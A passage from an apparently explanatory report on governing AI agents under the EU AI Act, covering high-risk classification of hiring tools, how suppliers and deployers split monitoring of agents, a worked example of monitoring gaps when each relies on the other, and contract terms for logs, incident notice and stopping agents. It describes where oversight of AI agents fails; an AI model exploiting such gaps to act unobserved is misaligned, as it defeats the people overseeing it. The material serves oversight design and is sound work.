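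The AI Act's rules on monitoring and logs for high-risk systems would probably not apply to the retailer's refund agent. The eight sensitive areas listed by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, do not include ordinary retail refunds. The retailer would still have to obey consumer law.

For hiring tools, the EU has avoided part of New York's mistake. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that ranks candidates counts as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A supplier can argue that a tool in a sensitive area isn't high-risk, but it must document its reasons before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see those reasons, whereas New York employers could exempt themselves without telling anyone.

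Deployers could still treat these duties as paperwork. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It suggests looking for a named reviewer, a clear trigger for intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It adds that many mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

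### When each side thinks the other is watching

Several companies may be involved in running one agent. HubSpot, which makes business software, sells agents called Breeze that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot selects the model automatically, and the customer fills in a template and decides what the agent may do. The agents need the customer's approval by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or can fully see.

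Each company in this arrangement can reasonably believe that another is doing the monitoring. The customer may assume that OpenAI or HubSpot would notice a misbehaving agent, while those companies may assume that the customer checks its own refunds. If the supplier and the customer each independently catch half of all violations, together they catch 75%. If each monitors less because it relies on the other and catches only 10%, together they catch 19%, although both can truthfully say that they monitor the agent.

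Suppliers and deployers also tend to notice different things. A supplier may spot a trick that customers are using against agents at 50 retailers, while each retailer sees only one odd refund. But the supplier usually can't tell whether a lamp arrived broken. Some deployers ask their supplier not to store their data, for good privacy reasons. That limits what the supplier can investigate later, so these deployers should expect to do more of the monitoring themselves.

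A contract could settle most of these questions in advance.

| Question | A term that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Who monitors what? | The supplier states which activity it monitors and how much of it, and the deployer accepts responsibility for the rest |
| Who has the logs? | The deployer can export a complete copy, and both sides keep theirs for a fixed period |
| What has changed? | The supplier gives notice of a new model or new hidden instructions and lets the deployer test them first |
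| Who hears about incidents? | Each side tells the other within 24 hours, and the supplier includes incidents at other customers with the same cause |
| Who can stop the agent? | The deployer can stop any single agent immediately, without shutting down the others |
| Does the monitoring work? | The deployer may plant test violations and learn whether the supplier flagged them |

Many contracts deal mainly with who pays if something goes wrong. That helps after an accident, but it doesn't make anyone monitor the agent. A deployer may even monitor less if its supplier will cover its losses, and a customer who was wrongly refused a refund gets nothing from an agreement between the two companies.

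EU law will require some of these terms. The company that provides a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. But the rule covers only the provider's agreements with its suppliers, so a company that just uses the finished system must still negotiate its own terms.

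A deployer can also become a provider by accident. If it uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, it can count as the provider of a new high-risk system under the AI Act. The original supplier must then give the deployer documentation, details of known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the supplier's terms can be enough to avoid this duty, and a deployer that overlooks it could take on a provider's responsibilities without the information it needs to meet them.

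Small companies can rarely negotiate with a large supplier. But a small retailer can still set firm limits in its payment service, keep its own copy of every tool call and read a sample of refusals without the supplier's agreement.
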